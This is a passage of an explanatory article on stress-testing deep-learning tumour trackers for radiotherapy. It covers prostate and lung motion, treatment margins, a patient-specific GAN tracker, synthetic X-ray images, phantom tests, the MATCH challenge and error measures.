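# Stress-testing deep-learning tumour trackers before clinical use

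## How deep-learning tumour tracking works in radiotherapy

Deep-learning tumour tracking uses a neural network to estimate where a tumour is while a radiotherapy beam is on. Radiotherapy kills cancer cells with radiation, usually high-energy X-rays, but it also damages healthy tissue, so doctors plan exactly where the dose should go. The tumour may then move during treatment, and the X-ray images that the treatment machine can take at that moment often show it barely or not at all. The tracking software, or tracker, estimates the tumour's position in each of these images. A network that does this well on images like those it was trained on may do it badly on others. Stress-testing a tracker means changing its input images by known amounts to find out where it starts to fail.

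### The beam, the moving target and the margin

The usual treatment machine is a linear accelerator, or linac. It uses microwaves to accelerate electrons, which strike a metal target and produce megavoltage X-rays. The beam comes from an arm, the gantry, which rotates around the patient so that radiation enters from many angles and adds up in the tumour.

Most modern linacs also carry a second, weaker X-ray source on the gantry, with a flat detector opposite. This kV imager takes pictures, called kV images, at the kilovoltage energies of ordinary diagnostic X-rays. Some machines have imagers fixed to the room instead. One is the robotic CyberKnife system, which Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Deep learning-based target tracking with X-ray images for radiotherapy*.

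How far a target moves depends on where it is in the body. Lung tumours can move up to 30 mm with breathing, according to *Fluoroscopy-Guided Motion Management in Particle Therapy* (Li, Furutani and Beltran, 2026). The prostate moves less, and less regularly. *Intrafractional prostate motion during external beam radiotherapy*, which draws on 8,660 recordings, describes fast shifts when muscles contract, shifts lasting up to tens of seconds as gas passes, and a slow drift backwards and towards the feet, probably as the bladder fills. By the tenth minute, the prostate was more than 3 mm out of place over 20% of the time.

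In *Impact of intra- and interfractional motion on the dose distribution*, Xing, Burleson and colleagues (2026) followed the prostate on MRI through 369 fractions (treatment sessions). They counted each direction separately and found lower figures. After ten minutes, the chance of a displacement above 3 mm was 8% front to back and 9% head to foot.

Treatment planners allow for such errors by irradiating a strip of tissue around the target. The width of the strip is the margin. Moran, Roche and colleagues (2026), in *Determination of institute-specific CTV-to-PTV prostate margins*, worked out the margin for their own hospital in Cork with a standard recipe:

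M = 2.5 Σ + 1.64 (√(σ² + σₚ²) − σₚ)

Here Σ is the spread of systematic errors, which stay the same throughout a patient's treatment, and σ is the spread of random errors, which change from one fraction to the next. The term σₚ describes how gradually the dose falls off at the beam's edge. With these factors, the recipe is meant to give the whole target at least 95% of the prescribed dose in 90% of patients.

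Towards the head, the Cork values were Σ = 2.58 mm, σ = 2.26 mm and σₚ = 3.48 mm. The systematic part of the margin is 6.45 mm and the random part is about 1.1 mm, which gives a total of 7.5 mm. Although Σ and σ are nearly equal, the systematic error needs about six times as much margin because it underdoses the same strip of tumour every day, whereas random error blurs the dose at the edge. The same arithmetic applies to a tracker, so a constant bias of 2 mm does more harm than a scatter of 2 mm around the true position.

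The Cork figures also show that even a perfect tracker would leave most of the margin in place. The largest contribution to the margin was disagreement between doctors about where the prostate ends, and movement during the fraction accounted for at most 0.81 mm.

A few millimetres still matter, because volume grows quickly with radius. Around a spherical prostate of 40 mL, a 2 mm margin adds about 12 mL of irradiated tissue and a 4 mm margin adds about 27 mL, some of it bladder and rectum. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Guided vs Computed Tomography–Guided Stereotactic Body Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Kishan, Ma and colleagues, 2023) compared these two margins in the randomised MIRAGE trial. Within 90 days, moderate or worse urinary side effects affected 24.4% of the men with the 2 mm margin and 43.4% of those with the 4 mm margin. Bowel side effects of the same severity affected 0% and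 10.5%. The men with the narrower margin were also treated on a different machine, which tracked the prostate on MRI and paused the beam when the prostate moved out of position, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the margin. Kishan and colleagues think the margin was probably the cause.

Movement can also reduce the dose the tumour receives. *Patient-specific prostate segmentation in kilovoltage images for radiation therapy intrafraction monitoring* (Mylonas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the SPARK trial, in which the prostate would have received 5% less than the planned dose in 11% of treatments without tracking, and in none with it. The effect depends on the margin. Xing and colleagues, whose patients had a 3 mm margin, found that the dose to the prostate hardly changed even in fractions with long excursions beyond 3 mm, while the dose to the bladder changed more.

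### Markers, bare anatomy and MRI

The established way to follow a prostate on kV images is to implant fiducial markers, which are small objects, often gold, that show up clearly on X-rays. Software then uses the markers' position as a stand-in for the tumour's. Neural networks can also locate these markers well. *Deep learning‐based CNN method for fiducial marker detection in kilovoltage X‐ray images* reports errors below 2 mm in over 95% of frames for liver patients, on linacs from two manufacturers.

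Most of the problems with markers come from implanting them. Implantation delays treatment and can cause infection or bleeding, and some patients cannot have it. In the lung, the needle may let air into the chest and collapse the lung. Li and colleagues cite series in which this happened to between 15% and 30% of patients. Markers can also migrate, and even when a marker stays in place, the organ position inferred from it may be wrong by 1 to 2 mm.

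Markerless tracking locates the tumour from the anatomy itself. Each pixel in a kV image combines the attenuation of everything along one ray. The prostate attenuates X-rays about as much as the soft tissue around it, and the pelvic bones attenuate them far more. The view also changes as the gantry turns. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Scalable Image Guidance* that the position must be ready within 500 milliseconds for the machine to respond. Li and colleagues found that in treatment with protons and heavier particles, only marker-based tracking had reached routine use, while markerless systems remained largely in research.

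MRI avoids the contrast problem because it shows soft tissue directly, and it adds no radiation. An MRI-linac combines an MRI scanner with a linac. In *Influence of gating and drift correction on prostate cancer treatment margins*, Sijtsema, Grimbergen and colleagues (2026) describe how their hospital in Utrecht used one to treat 93 men. The machine took an image slice every two seconds and stopped the beam when the prostate was 3 mm or more out of place or when tracking quality fell too low. Operators corrected slower drift by hand. Based on these results, the hospital adopted a 2 mm margin in every direction. The tracking software in such machines is mostly conventional. According to *MR-linac*, commercial systems match each image to a template or deform one image to fit another.

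However, MRI-linacs are expensive, and treatment on them can be slow. In MIRAGE, the median delivery time was 1,133 seconds with MRI guidance and 232 seconds without it. Mylonas and colleagues cite a worldwide survey in which 71% of centres wanted to introduce this kind of motion management but lacked the resources. Markerless tracking on kV images is appealing because most linacs already have a kV imager.

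### One tracker, from planning scan to position

For their patient-specific prostate tracker, Mylonas and colleagues trained a separate network for each man, using only data available before his first treatment.

These data begin with the planning CT, a three-dimensional scan made days or weeks ahead, on which a doctor outlines the prostate. The network needs two-dimensional X-ray images with the prostate marked on them, and nobody can supply real ones, since clinicians cannot make out the prostate on a kV image well enough to draw it. The substitute is the digitally reconstructed radiograph, or DRR, a synthetic X-ray image computed from a CT scan. Software traces a straight ray from an imaginary X-ray source through the scan to each pixel and applies the Beer–Lambert law:

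I = I₀ exp(−Σ μᵢ Δxᵢ)

I₀ is the intensity that enters the body and I is the intensity that comes out. Each piece of tissue along the ray contributes its thickness Δxᵢ times its attenuation coefficient μᵢ, and Σ adds up these contributions. The software also projects the doctor's outline of the prostate along the same rays, so every synthetic image comes with a matching picture of the prostate's correct position.

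Mylonas and colleagues computed one such pair for every degree of a full circle. They repeated this 100 times, each time randomly shifting the scan by up to 10 mm and rotating it by up to 10 degrees to imitate changes in how the patient lies on the couch. That gave 36,000 DRRs per patient.

The network is a conditional generative adversarial network, or conditional GAN, which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G takes an X-ray image x and produces a picture G(x) of where the prostate should be. It has a common design for medical images called a U-Net, which compresses the image to extract its broad features and then expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The discriminator D receives an X-ray image together with a prostate picture and estimates the probability that the pair comes from the training set and not from the generator. "Conditional"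 refers to the X-ray image, which both networks receive. Training looks for the G that minimises, and the D that maximises, the expression

E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x)))] + 100 · E[‖y − G(x)‖₁]

where y is the true prostate picture and E an average over the training data. The discriminator raises the first two terms by telling real pairs from generated ones. The generator lowers the second by producing pictures that pass as real. The last term adds up the pixel-by-pixel difference between the generated picture and the true one, and the factor of 100 gives it a heavy weight.

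An adversarial loss rewards output that looks like a prostate, but a realistic outline can still be in the wrong place. Mylonas and colleagues found that, in the patients with the worst results, the outline's shape still agreed well with the true shape but its centre was off. A plausible outline is therefore weak evidence that the position is correct.

Training took 9.7 hours per patient on average, including the computation of the DRRs. During treatment only the generator would run, at about 10 milliseconds per image. Simple rules then convert its output into a position. The software applies a threshold of 10% to produce a black-and-white mask and, if the mask has several unconnected regions, keeps the largest. The treatment machine would receive the centroid of that region, which is the average position of its pixels. A further algorithm would have to infer the third coordinate, since one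 projection contains no information about movement along the ray.

This sequence has no step for withholding a doubtful estimate. If another structure produced a larger region than the prostate, the rule would select that structure and report its centre. Mylonas and colleagues suggest adding a confidence measure so that poor estimates do not interrupt a treatment that is going well.

### The test on 30 patients

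The test was retrospective, so the tracker did not control the beam or couch. It covered two fractions from each of 30 men at four Australian hospitals, with 500 real kV images per fraction. Because nobody can mark the prostate on these images by eye, Mylonas and colleagues determined its true position with two methods, each used for a different group of patients.

| | Markers masked out | No markers |
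|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 | 14 |
| Images | 16,000 | 14,000 |
| Source of the true position | Markers, located in every image | Cone-beam CT, one average position per fraction |
| Mean absolute deviation, front–back or sideways | 1.4 mm | 1.4 mm |
| Mean absolute deviation, along the body | 1.5 mm | 1.6 mm |
| Middle 90% of errors, front–back or sideways | −2.4 to 4.0 mm | −2.8 to 3.1 mm |
| Middle 90% of errors, along the body | −3.4 to 3.5 mm | −4.0 to 2.6 mm |

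The mean absolute deviation is the average size of the errors, regardless of sign. Front–back and sideways errors share a row because the horizontal axis of the image shifts between these two directions as the gantry turns.

Each man in the masked group had three gold markers in his prostate. Mylonas and colleagues located the markers in every image with an earlier network and checked the results by hand. They used the markers to align the projected outline of the prostate with the image. Then they erased the markers, using values interpolated from the surrounding pixels, so that the tracker could not simply follow the markers.

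This method gives a true position for each image, so it can show whether the tracker follows movement. The size of the error barely correlated with the size of the movement (0.113 and −0.073 in the two directions). If the network always returned the planned position, its errors would grow with the movement, so the low correlation is good evidence that it responds to the prostate. The method cannot separate the tracker's error from the markers' own error of 1 to 2 mm in locating the organ. Manual inspection also showed only that a person could not see any markers, and a network might still detect traces of the filling.

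The other group never had markers. Their true position came from cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan that the linac builds from several hundred kV images while the gantry turns around the patient. An expert aligned this scan with the planning CT, and the resulting shift was used as the true position for all 500 images of the fraction. Errors in this group were about the same size, so the tracker is unlikely to have depended on traces of erased metal. But this is an average position, so it cannot show whether the tracker follows movement. A network that always returned the correct average position would score very well, while one that correctly followed a brief movement would be scored as wrong. The alignment is also uncertain by 1 to 3 mm.

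Both methods rely on the outline drawn on the planning CT, and neither accounts for changes in the prostate's shape since then. The uncertainty in the ground truth is about as large as the measured error, so the 1.4 mm figure does not reflect the tracker's error alone. The 30,000 images come from 60 fractions and include many near-duplicates, so the image count somewhat overstates the amount of independent data.

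Some errors were much larger than the averages and would matter in the clinic. In the masked group, the tracked position was off by 3.4 mm or more along the body in at least one image in ten, well over a 2 mm margin. Mylonas and colleagues acknowledge that the error was often larger than the movement, and that shifting the treatment couch in response would probably not reduce the overall uncertainty. They see more promise in detecting large movements and pausing the beam only when a displacement lasts.

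### Where treatment images depart from training images

An image is in-distribution if it comes from the same range of patients, machines and conditions as the training images. Distribution shift is a difference between the training images and the images the model processes in use.

Strictly, the only in-distribution images for the prostate tracker are more DRRs from the same man's planning CT, within the same 10 mm and 10 degrees. Every real kV image already involves a distribution shift, and the errors in the table include its effect. Mylonas and colleagues report that an earlier prostate network, by Zhao and colleagues, had a mean absolute deviation of 1.58 to 1.67 mm on simulated images and 2.29 mm on real ones from some of the patients, which gives some idea of how large the effect can be.

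Further shifts can enter at almost every point in the chain:

- DRRs leave out part of the physics. Jungreuthmayer, Arnold and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of attenuation-based simulated X-ray images for image-guided radiotherapy*, calibrated their simulation to the imaging system, which classical DRRs do not attempt. It still did not model scattered X-rays or beam hardening, the rise in a beam's average energy as the body absorbs its weaker rays. In prostate patients the simulated pixels differed from the real ones by 4.0% of the full range on average.
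- The patient changes after the planning CT. In the same prostate patients the correlation between simulated and real images was 0.94 near the target but only 0.60 over the whole image, largely because of differences in the surrounding anatomy, such as the position of a balloon in the rectum.
- Organs move relative to the bones. The random shifts in training moved the whole body as one block. Mylonas and colleagues tried moving the prostate separately and deforming the tissue around it, and found no improvement.
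- Rotations can exceed the training range. Moran and colleagues worked with published spreads of 6.6 degrees (systematic) and 4.6 degrees (random) for the forward and backward tilt of the prostate, which would make tilts beyond 10 degrees fairly common.
- Imaging conditions are worse while the beam is on. The test images came from patient set-up, when there is no scatter from the treatment beam. In the masked group the images taken during treatment covered too small a field for the network to use at all.
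- Metal may be present in one set of images and absent from the other. Nine of the 156 men in MIRAGE had a hip replacement.
- Machines differ, even within one hospital. Two of the three imaging systems that Jungreuthmayer and colleagues calibrated had nearly the same incident intensity, and the third deviated by roughly 23%. Simulating one system's images with the deviating system's intensity more than doubled the pixel error.

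Mylonas and colleagues argue that robustness is not a concern for their study, because each network is trained for one patient and results were similar across four hospitals. Patient-specific training does remove the risk that a patient will be unlike those in the training set, but it makes the network depend on a single scan from a single day. All four hospitals also used TrueBeam linacs from the same manufacturer, so the similar results are little evidence of how the networks would handle the shifts in the list.

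Other groups have tried to narrow the gap between training and use. Yan, Fujii and Shiinoki (2025), in *Marker-Less Lung Tumor Tracking from Real-Time Color X-Ray Fluoroscopic Images*, trained one network to turn real X-ray images into clean, DRR-like ones and another to find the tumour in the result, without retraining for each patient. Their median 3D error was 1.53 mm, in only seven lung patients. Wang and colleagues trained on real images from a lung or liver patient's first fraction and tested on images from later days. That removes the difference between synthetic and real images, but a hospital would have no tracker for the first fraction and would still need another way to locate the tumour in those images.

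## What a stress test is and how the tumour's true position is known

A tester can reproduce many of the differences between training images and treatment images, one at a time and to a chosen degree. The difficulty is still knowing exactly where the tumour is while doing so.

### The parts of a stress test

A stress test needs four things:

- a base image, on which the tracker normally works well
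- a controlled change to that image with a known severity, such as a rotation of 5 degrees or half the imaging dose
- a true tumour position that the tester still knows after the change
- a tolerance, which is the largest tracking error that counts as acceptable.

Let x be the base image, T_s the change at severity s, t_s the tumour's true position after the change, and f the tracker. With a tolerance of τ millimetres, the tracker passes at severity s if

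‖f(T_s(x)) − t_s‖ ≤ τ

The tester raises s from zero until the tracker fails, and the lowest severity at which it fails is the breaking point.

The true position depends on s because some changes move the tumour. Added noise does not move it, but if the tester shifts the planning CT by 5 mm before computing a DRR, the true position also shifts by 5 mm. A tracker that returned the same position as before would then be wrong by 5 mm, even though its output would look stable.

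External validation, which is distinct from stress testing, measures a model on images from patients or hospitals that played no part in its development. Those images differ from the training images in many ways at once and by unmeasured amounts, so the cause of any drop in accuracy is unclear. If accuracy holds, the result applies only to the differences that happened to be in the sample.

Data augmentation alters images in much the same way as a stress test, but during training. The developer shifts, rotates or darkens the training images so that the network learns to cope with such changes. Mylonas and colleagues did this by randomly shifting and rotating the planning CT. This training does not guarantee stable output. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* covers models that detect melanoma in photographs of skin. Rotations, horizontal flips and changes in brightness and contrast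 altered one model's predicted probability of melanoma by a median of only 0.014. Yet in one test set, 16 of 101 lesions received inconsistent predictions, because small changes moved the predicted probability across the decision threshold. Averaging the predictions over several altered copies of each image did not improve the model's accuracy.

Testers can also mistakenly test a network with the same kinds of alterations used to train it. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) describes a network that estimates children's bone age from hand X-rays. It reports running the training augmentation software on the validation images and calls this a computational stress test. The mean error was 5.6 months, compared with 6.8 months for an earlier prize-winning model. The validation images were new to the network, but the alterations came from the range used in training. The result is therefore good evidence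 that the training worked, but it doesn't indicate where the network would fail.

Hospitals also run routine quality assurance (QA) checks on their machines. A physicist places a test object at a known position under standard conditions and confirms that the machine's reading is within a fixed limit. Passing these checks does not show how the tracker handles a noisy image of a rotated patient. Acceptance testing of a new system sometimes goes a little further. *Commissioning and clinical implementation of an MLC tracking system* reports that a markerless tracker had an average root-mean-square error of 0.80 mm on a moving phantom. The error was 0.94 mm in a run with a deliberate 2 mm offset. That run is close to a stress test, but it used only one severity, so it cannot show at what point the tracker fails.

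### From held-out accuracy to safety in the clinic

Developers usually report a tracker's accuracy on held-out images, which they did not use for training. Anyone who concludes from this accuracy that the tracker is safe to use is making at least four assumptions.

1. *The held-out images cover the conditions of treatment.* Offsets and rotations beyond the training range break this premise, and so do extra noise, scattered radiation, metal and an unfamiliar machine. In each case the tracker receives images unlike any in the test.
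2. *The positions recorded as true are correct.* Changes in anatomy break this premise, besides making the images unfamiliar. If a full rectum has deformed the prostate since the planning CT, the test scores the tracker against an outdated outline.
3. *A low average error means that dangerous errors are rare.* Decoys break this premise, because a bright structure may overlap the tumour at only a few gantry angles. A tracker that is 1 mm off in 95% of images and 20 mm off in the other 5% has an average error just under 2 mm. Adversarial images break it too. Someone has searched for them, and an average over ordinary images contains no information about how long such a search would take.
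4. *An accurate position leads to an accurately placed beam.* Delay breaks this premise, since the tumour keeps moving while the computer calculates and the machine responds. Altered images cannot expose this problem. It takes a test of the whole machine, running live.

Stress-testing only partly closes the gap between test results and clinical use. Instead of assuming that the test covered the conditions found in the clinic, the tester can make the narrower claim that the tracker stays within tolerance under certain changes, up to certain severities. Someone still has to judge whether those are the changes that matter.

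### The bone-age model

A well-known case from elsewhere in medical imaging shows that external validation and stress-testing can give very different results. Doctors estimate a child's skeletal maturity, or bone age, from an X-ray of the hand. In 2017, a model from the company 16Bit won a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) competition for software that does this. Its estimates had a concordance of 0.991 with those of radiologists.

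Researchers at the University of Maryland later tested the model and published the results in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* reports that they used 1,425 images from the competition and 1,202 from the Digital Hand Atlas, a collection new to the model. On unaltered images, the mean error was 6.8 months for the competition set and 6.9 months for the atlas, so the model passed by the usual standard of external validation.

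The researchers then altered the images and compared the new predictions with the old ones. AuntMinnie's *Bone age prediction models may not perform as well in real world* lists the simple alterations they used: rotations, flips, changes in brightness and contrast, inverted pixels, an added left-or-right marker, and changes from the original resolution of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Predictions became inconsistent, and clinically significant errors, those large enough to matter for a diagnosis, became more frequent.

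In this study's original paper, 57% is the share of image transformations for which the model's rate of clinically significant errors on the atlas images differed significantly from its rate on unaltered ones. Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* instead gives 57% as the share of the model's readings of atlas images that contained such errors. The paper's finding is serious, but much milder than a model being badly wrong more than half the time.

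*Stress testing deep learning models* notes that not all of the altered images went through a normal clinic's quality checks, where a radiographer might well have caught an upside-down or inverted picture. That would make the model look worse than it is in practice. However, both collections were carefully curated, which would make it look better. A tracker has less protection from faulty images, because nobody can inspect several images per second while the beam is on.

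The bone-age test was also easier to build than a test for a tracker. Turning an image does not change the child's bone age, so the radiologists' original answer remained valid for every altered image. For a tracker, the tester has to calculate or measure the tumour's new position.

### Where the true position can come from

Testers have four main sources of images, and each involves a different compromise between realism and certainty about the tumour's position.

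| Source of images | Source of the true position | Main weakness | Control over the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRs | Computed from the outline on the CT | Simplified physics | Almost complete |
| Moving phantom | Programmed motion of a platform | Simplified anatomy, often rigid | Motion, set-up and machine settings |
| Recorded patient images | Implanted markers or cone-beam CT | True position uncertain by 1 to 3 mm | Digital changes to finished images |
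| Tracker running silently beside a treatment | Implanted markers or another monitoring system | Few patients, uncertain true position | None |

DRRs allow the most precise stress tests. The tester can rotate the CT by exactly 7 degrees, insert a metal rod or change the noise level, and the software computes the tumour's new position along with the image. That position is exact only relative to the outline a doctor drew, but errors in the outline stay the same as the change is made more severe. The larger problem is that a tracker that stays accurate after a change to a DRR may not stay accurate after the same change in a real X-ray image.

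### Making DRRs more realistic

Simple ray tracing leaves out electronic noise and the detector's response, as well as scatter and beam hardening. *RealDRR* (Dhont, Verellen and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways to add these effects.

One way is to measure these effects on a particular machine with phantoms and build them into the calculation. Another is Monte Carlo simulation, which follows a very large number of individual photons through the body. It is accurate if the machine's settings are known, but too slow to produce the thousands of images a network needs. A program called DeepDRR is faster. One neural network sorts the CT into different tissues, the software projects these onto the detector, a second network estimates the scatter, and a formula adds noise. The second network was trained on Monte Carlo results, so the slow simulation has to be run only once.

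Dhont and colleagues trained a network to learn these effects from real images instead of modelling the physics. Their method, RealDRR, has two steps. First, a ray tracer adds up the CT values along each ray to produce a raw projection with correct geometry but incorrect brightness. A conditional GAN then turns this projection into a realistic X-ray image. The prostate tracker of Mylonas and colleagues uses the same type of network for a different purpose. Dhont and colleagues trained theirs on raw projections, each paired with a real image taken from the same angle during a cone-beam CT scan on the linac.

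The data came from a thorax phantom, three patients with pelvic tumours and three with brain tumours. After training on 800 images from two pelvic patients, the network produced images of the third with a mean pixel error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.06 for DeepDRR and 0.27 for raw projections, both averaged over all three pelvic patients. When the same network produced images of heads, its error rose to 0.05, so distribution shift also degrades the translation itself.

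Pixel errors have little direct meaning for tracking, so Dhont and colleagues also cut small patches, or templates, from the synthetic images and had software search for them in the real images. For the smallest patches, the table gives the average distance between where the software found the patch and where it belonged.

| Method | Pelvis | Head |
|---|---|---|
| RealDRR | 1.5 mm | 1.8 mm |
| DeepDRR | 3.3 mm | 29.4 mm |
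| Raw projection | 48.6 mm | 65.7 mm |

The figures for raw projections overstate the benefit somewhat. These projections summed CT values without converting them to X-ray attenuation, so they were cruder than the DRRs most trackers train on. Template matching also compares brightness patterns directly, and a neural network may be more or less sensitive to errors in those patterns. Dhont and colleagues did not test their images on a deep-learning tracker.

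More importantly for stress-testing, Dhont and colleagues also found that the network sometimes moved anatomical landmarks when it was trained on a single patient. The patient's planning CT and cone-beam images came from different days, so the network learned to reproduce changes in anatomy as well as differences in brightness. The resulting image looks more real, but the tumour may no longer be where the label places it. A tracker that correctly found the tumour would then score poorly. Landmarks stayed in place after training on two patients, so Dhont and colleagues recommend using at least two. Because the study included so few patients, it would be wise to repeat the landmark check for each newly trained network.

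### Testing on the simulator used for training

Suppose a developer trains a tracker on DRRs and tests it on new DRRs computed with the same software. The test images show the patient in new positions, but they share with the training images everything the software does the same way each time, including the missing scatter, the clean background and the sharpness of the edges. The network may depend on any of these features, and the test cannot reveal this because every test image has them.

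If both sets of images come from the same CT, the anatomy is identical too. The network can then find the tumour by recognising its surroundings, which may be arranged differently on the day of treatment.

The effect also applies to stress tests. A tester who adds noise to a DRR starts from an image ideally suited to the tracker. A real image already has scatter, noise and altered anatomy, which may bring the tracker closer to failure before the tester adds anything. A breaking point measured on DRRs is therefore likely to overstate how much added noise the tracker can tolerate on real images. Dhont and colleagues mention a tracker by Hirai and colleagues, also trained on DRRs, whose errors looked promising in training but grew on actual X-ray images.

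Testers can get less inflated results by computing the test images with different software and from a CT taken on a different day. They can also test on real images. Mori (2020), in *Real-time markerless tumour tracking with patient-specific deep learning*, trained a network on DRRs from a phantom's 4D-CT, a scan sorted by breathing phase, and tested it on the physical phantom, which was made of epoxy. Tracking accuracy was 100% for a 3 cm spherical mass and 94.7% for a 2 cm one. The network worked on real images after training on synthetic ones, although a smooth sphere is easier to track than most tumours.

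### A phantom procedure for a standard linac

A phantom is an object that resembles part of the body on X-rays. If a motorised platform moves it along a programmed path, the tester knows the tumour's position at every moment. The images also contain real scatter and noise.

In *The first prospective implementation of markerless lung target tracking*, Mueller, Zolfaghari and colleagues tested a tracker live on an ordinary linac with a lung phantom. Earlier tests of the method had used recorded images. The linac ran in its clinical QA mode while a separate computer captured each kV image from the video signal. The software found the tumour's projection in the image and estimated its three-dimensional position with a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. Processing each image took about a tenth of a second.

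The procedure had three tests. The phantom stood still at seven positions, then moved along five paths recorded from patients, and finally moved while the operators interrupted the treatment. Mueller and colleagues had set a limit of 5 mm in any direction on the margin, the extra width needed to cover tracking errors.

| Direction | Range of mean errors | Margin needed for tracking errors |
|---|---|---|
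| Left–right | 0.0 to 0.9 mm | 0.4 to 3.2 mm |
| Head–foot | −0.6 to −0.1 mm | 0.7 to 1.6 mm |
| Front–back | −0.7 to 0.1 mm | 0.8 to 1.5 mm |

The tracker passed. The mean errors are smaller than the margins because positive and negative errors cancel in a mean, while the margin also has to cover the scatter. The mean sideways error was at most 0.9 mm, but the sideways margin was up to 3.2 mm. The tracker would therefore have failed a 2 mm limit, like the margin in the narrower arm of MIRAGE.

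Errors were larger when the tumour moved a lot sideways or front to back but only a little in the head–foot direction. This is probably because the kV source circles the patient, so head–foot movement is visible in every image, while movement in the other two directions lies partly along the ray at most angles. The software has to infer the hidden part from the movement it can see, which is harder when the tumour barely moves in the head–foot direction. A test that used only typical breathing, in which head–foot movement dominates, could easily have missed these larger errors.

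### The MATCH challenge

The Markerless Lung Target Tracking Challenge (MATCH) tested trackers from many institutions with the same phantom and scoring rule. Marco Mueller and Paul Keall of the University of Sydney led it for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM).

The phantom was a 3D-printed copy of a patient's chest, with blood vessels, windpipe and bones. It had three tumours in the right lung. The challenge used the two with a density close to water's and left out the third, which was less dense and would probably have been harder to see. A platform moved the phantom along paths measured in patients. The organisers had decided in advance to rank entries by the share of tracked positions within 2 mm of the tumour's true position. They also recorded the shares within 1 mm and 3 mm.

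Participants could enter one or both of two arms. The simulated arm used real X-ray images of the phantom, which staff at Aarhus University Hospital had recorded during four deliveries of a rotating-beam treatment. *MArkerless lung target Tracking CHallenge (MATCH) dataset* (Mueller, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the recordings in detail. The kV imager took 11 images per second at right angles to the treatment beam, and a second detector took 12.7 images per second using the treatment beam itself. Participants received the planning data and these images, but not the motion paths, and then ran their trackers on the images.

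In the experimental arm, the organisers shipped the phantom and platform to the participants, who tracked the tumour live on their own machines during a full treatment of the phantom. Mueller, Poulsen and colleagues report in *The markerless lung target tracking AAPM Grand Challenge (MATCH) results* that 30 institutions registered and the organisers received 15 sets of results.

| | Simulated arm | Experimental arm |
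|---|---|---|
| Results submitted | 4 | 11 |
| Motion paths | 4, hidden from participants | 5, supplied to participants |
| Images | Recorded in Aarhus | Taken on each participant's machine |
| Positions within 2 mm, worst to best entry | 50% to 92% | 39% to 96% |

The experimental entries were two CyberKnife systems, two Radixact systems, one Vero, one system from the company C-RAD, and five research trackers on TrueBeam linacs. Accuray, which makes the Radixact and the CyberKnife, announced that a Radixact had come first and a CyberKnife second (Accuray, 2021). Since the 2 mm share decided the ranking, the 96% presumably belongs to the Radixact entry from Montefiore Health System in New York. Mueller and colleagues found that several approaches tracked the tumour with sub-millimetre accuracy and precision.

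The gap between 39% and 96% is the most useful result. All these teams had a working markerless tracker and an easier target than a patient, yet the weakest entry was more than 2 mm off for most of the treatment. Even so, treatment with markerless tracking always outperformed treatment with no adaptation to motion, according to a preliminary finding that Marco Mueller described in ESTRO's *MArkerless lung target Tracking CHallenge (MATCH)* (2021), an interview for a European radiotherapy newsletter.

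MATCH is weak evidence about neural networks in particular because, according to Dhont and colleagues, the CyberKnife and the Vero find the tumour by matching templates from DRRs to the live images, without a network trained for each patient.

The MATCH phantom also moved as one rigid block, so its bones moved with the tumour. In a patient, the tumour moves past ribs and a spine that stay almost still. A tracker that mistakenly locked onto a rib could still have followed the motion correctly in MATCH, so the challenge could not expose one of the most important failures in markerless tracking. Marco Mueller said in the interview that accurate tracking in this phantom was "necessary but not sufficient" for showing clinical usefulness, and called for a deformable chest phantom with repeatable motion.

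The breathing in MATCH may also have been too regular. *Feasibility of markerless real‐time tumor tracking volumetric modulated arc therapy* describes a tracker that infers the tumour's position from the diaphragm. It was tested on breathing with drifting baselines and changing depth, which were less common in MATCH. In the best configuration, its head–foot errors had a standard deviation of 4.0 mm. This tracker uses a different method, so the errors can't be attributed to irregular breathing alone.

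MATCH is more a benchmark than a stress test. Its simulated arm paired one tumour with the "high complexity" and "high motion range" paths, and the other tumour with the two "mean" paths. If a tracker did worse on the first tumour, the cause could be either the motion or the tumour. A stress test on the same equipment would keep the tumour and the path fixed and enlarge the motion step by step.

### Patient images, recorded and live

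Recorded images from real treatments have the realism that DRRs and phantoms lack, but the tumour's position is uncertain, as it was in the test by Mylonas and colleagues. This uncertainty does less damage to a stress test than to an ordinary accuracy test. Suppose the recorded position is t + b, where t is the true position and b an unknown error. For a change that leaves the tumour in place, such as added noise, the measured errors before and after are

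f(x) − (t + b) and f(x′) − (t + b)

where x′ is the altered image. Subtracting one from the other leaves f(x′) − f(x), and b disappears. The tester knows exactly how far the noise moved the estimate, even without knowing exactly where the tumour was. Whether the tracker has exceeded a 2 mm tolerance is harder to say, because a shift in the estimate may bring it closer to the tumour or take it further away.

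Recorded images also limit what a tester can change. Noise is easy to add to a finished X-ray image but very hard to remove. Testing the effect of patient tilt requires a CT scan or a phantom, because tilt changes which tissues overlap and a flat image can't be altered to show this.

A tracker can also run during real treatments without influencing the beam. *Monitoring lung motion*, by Crispin, Chrystall and colleagues, describes the start of VALKIM, a trial of this kind in lung patients. Patients receive their usual treatment while the linac takes kV images throughout for the markerless software to use. The first two patients also had markers implanted to provide the tumour's true position. The drawback is that patients undergo extra imaging and, in these two cases, the implantation that markerless tracking is meant to avoid.

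Silent running exposes the tracker to changes that no tester thought to simulate, in the combinations that really occur, but the team cannot control them. If the tracker loses a tumour while the patient is coughing and a rib is crossing the field, the team cannot separate the two possible causes from the recording alone. They can then rebuild the scene in DRRs or with a phantom and vary one factor at a time.

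## Measuring the gap between normal accuracy and accuracy under stress

A single fraction can produce several hundred images, and every image with a known tumour position gives one tracking error. Testers have to reduce these errors to a few numbers to compare a tracker's accuracy under stress with its normal accuracy. The choice of measure can determine whether the same errors look harmless or dangerous.

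### From a list of errors to a few numbers

The error in any one direction is the estimated coordinate minus the true one, so it can be positive or negative. The mean of these signed errors is the tracker's bias, and their standard deviation (SD) measures how widely they scatter around it. The mean can be near zero even when individual errors are large, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The diaphragm-based tracker in *Feasibility of markerless real‐time tumor tracking volumetric modulated arc therapy* had a mean head–foot error of only −0.7 mm, but an SD of 4.0 mm. If its errors were normally distributed, about 22% of them would be larger than 5 mm in magnitude.

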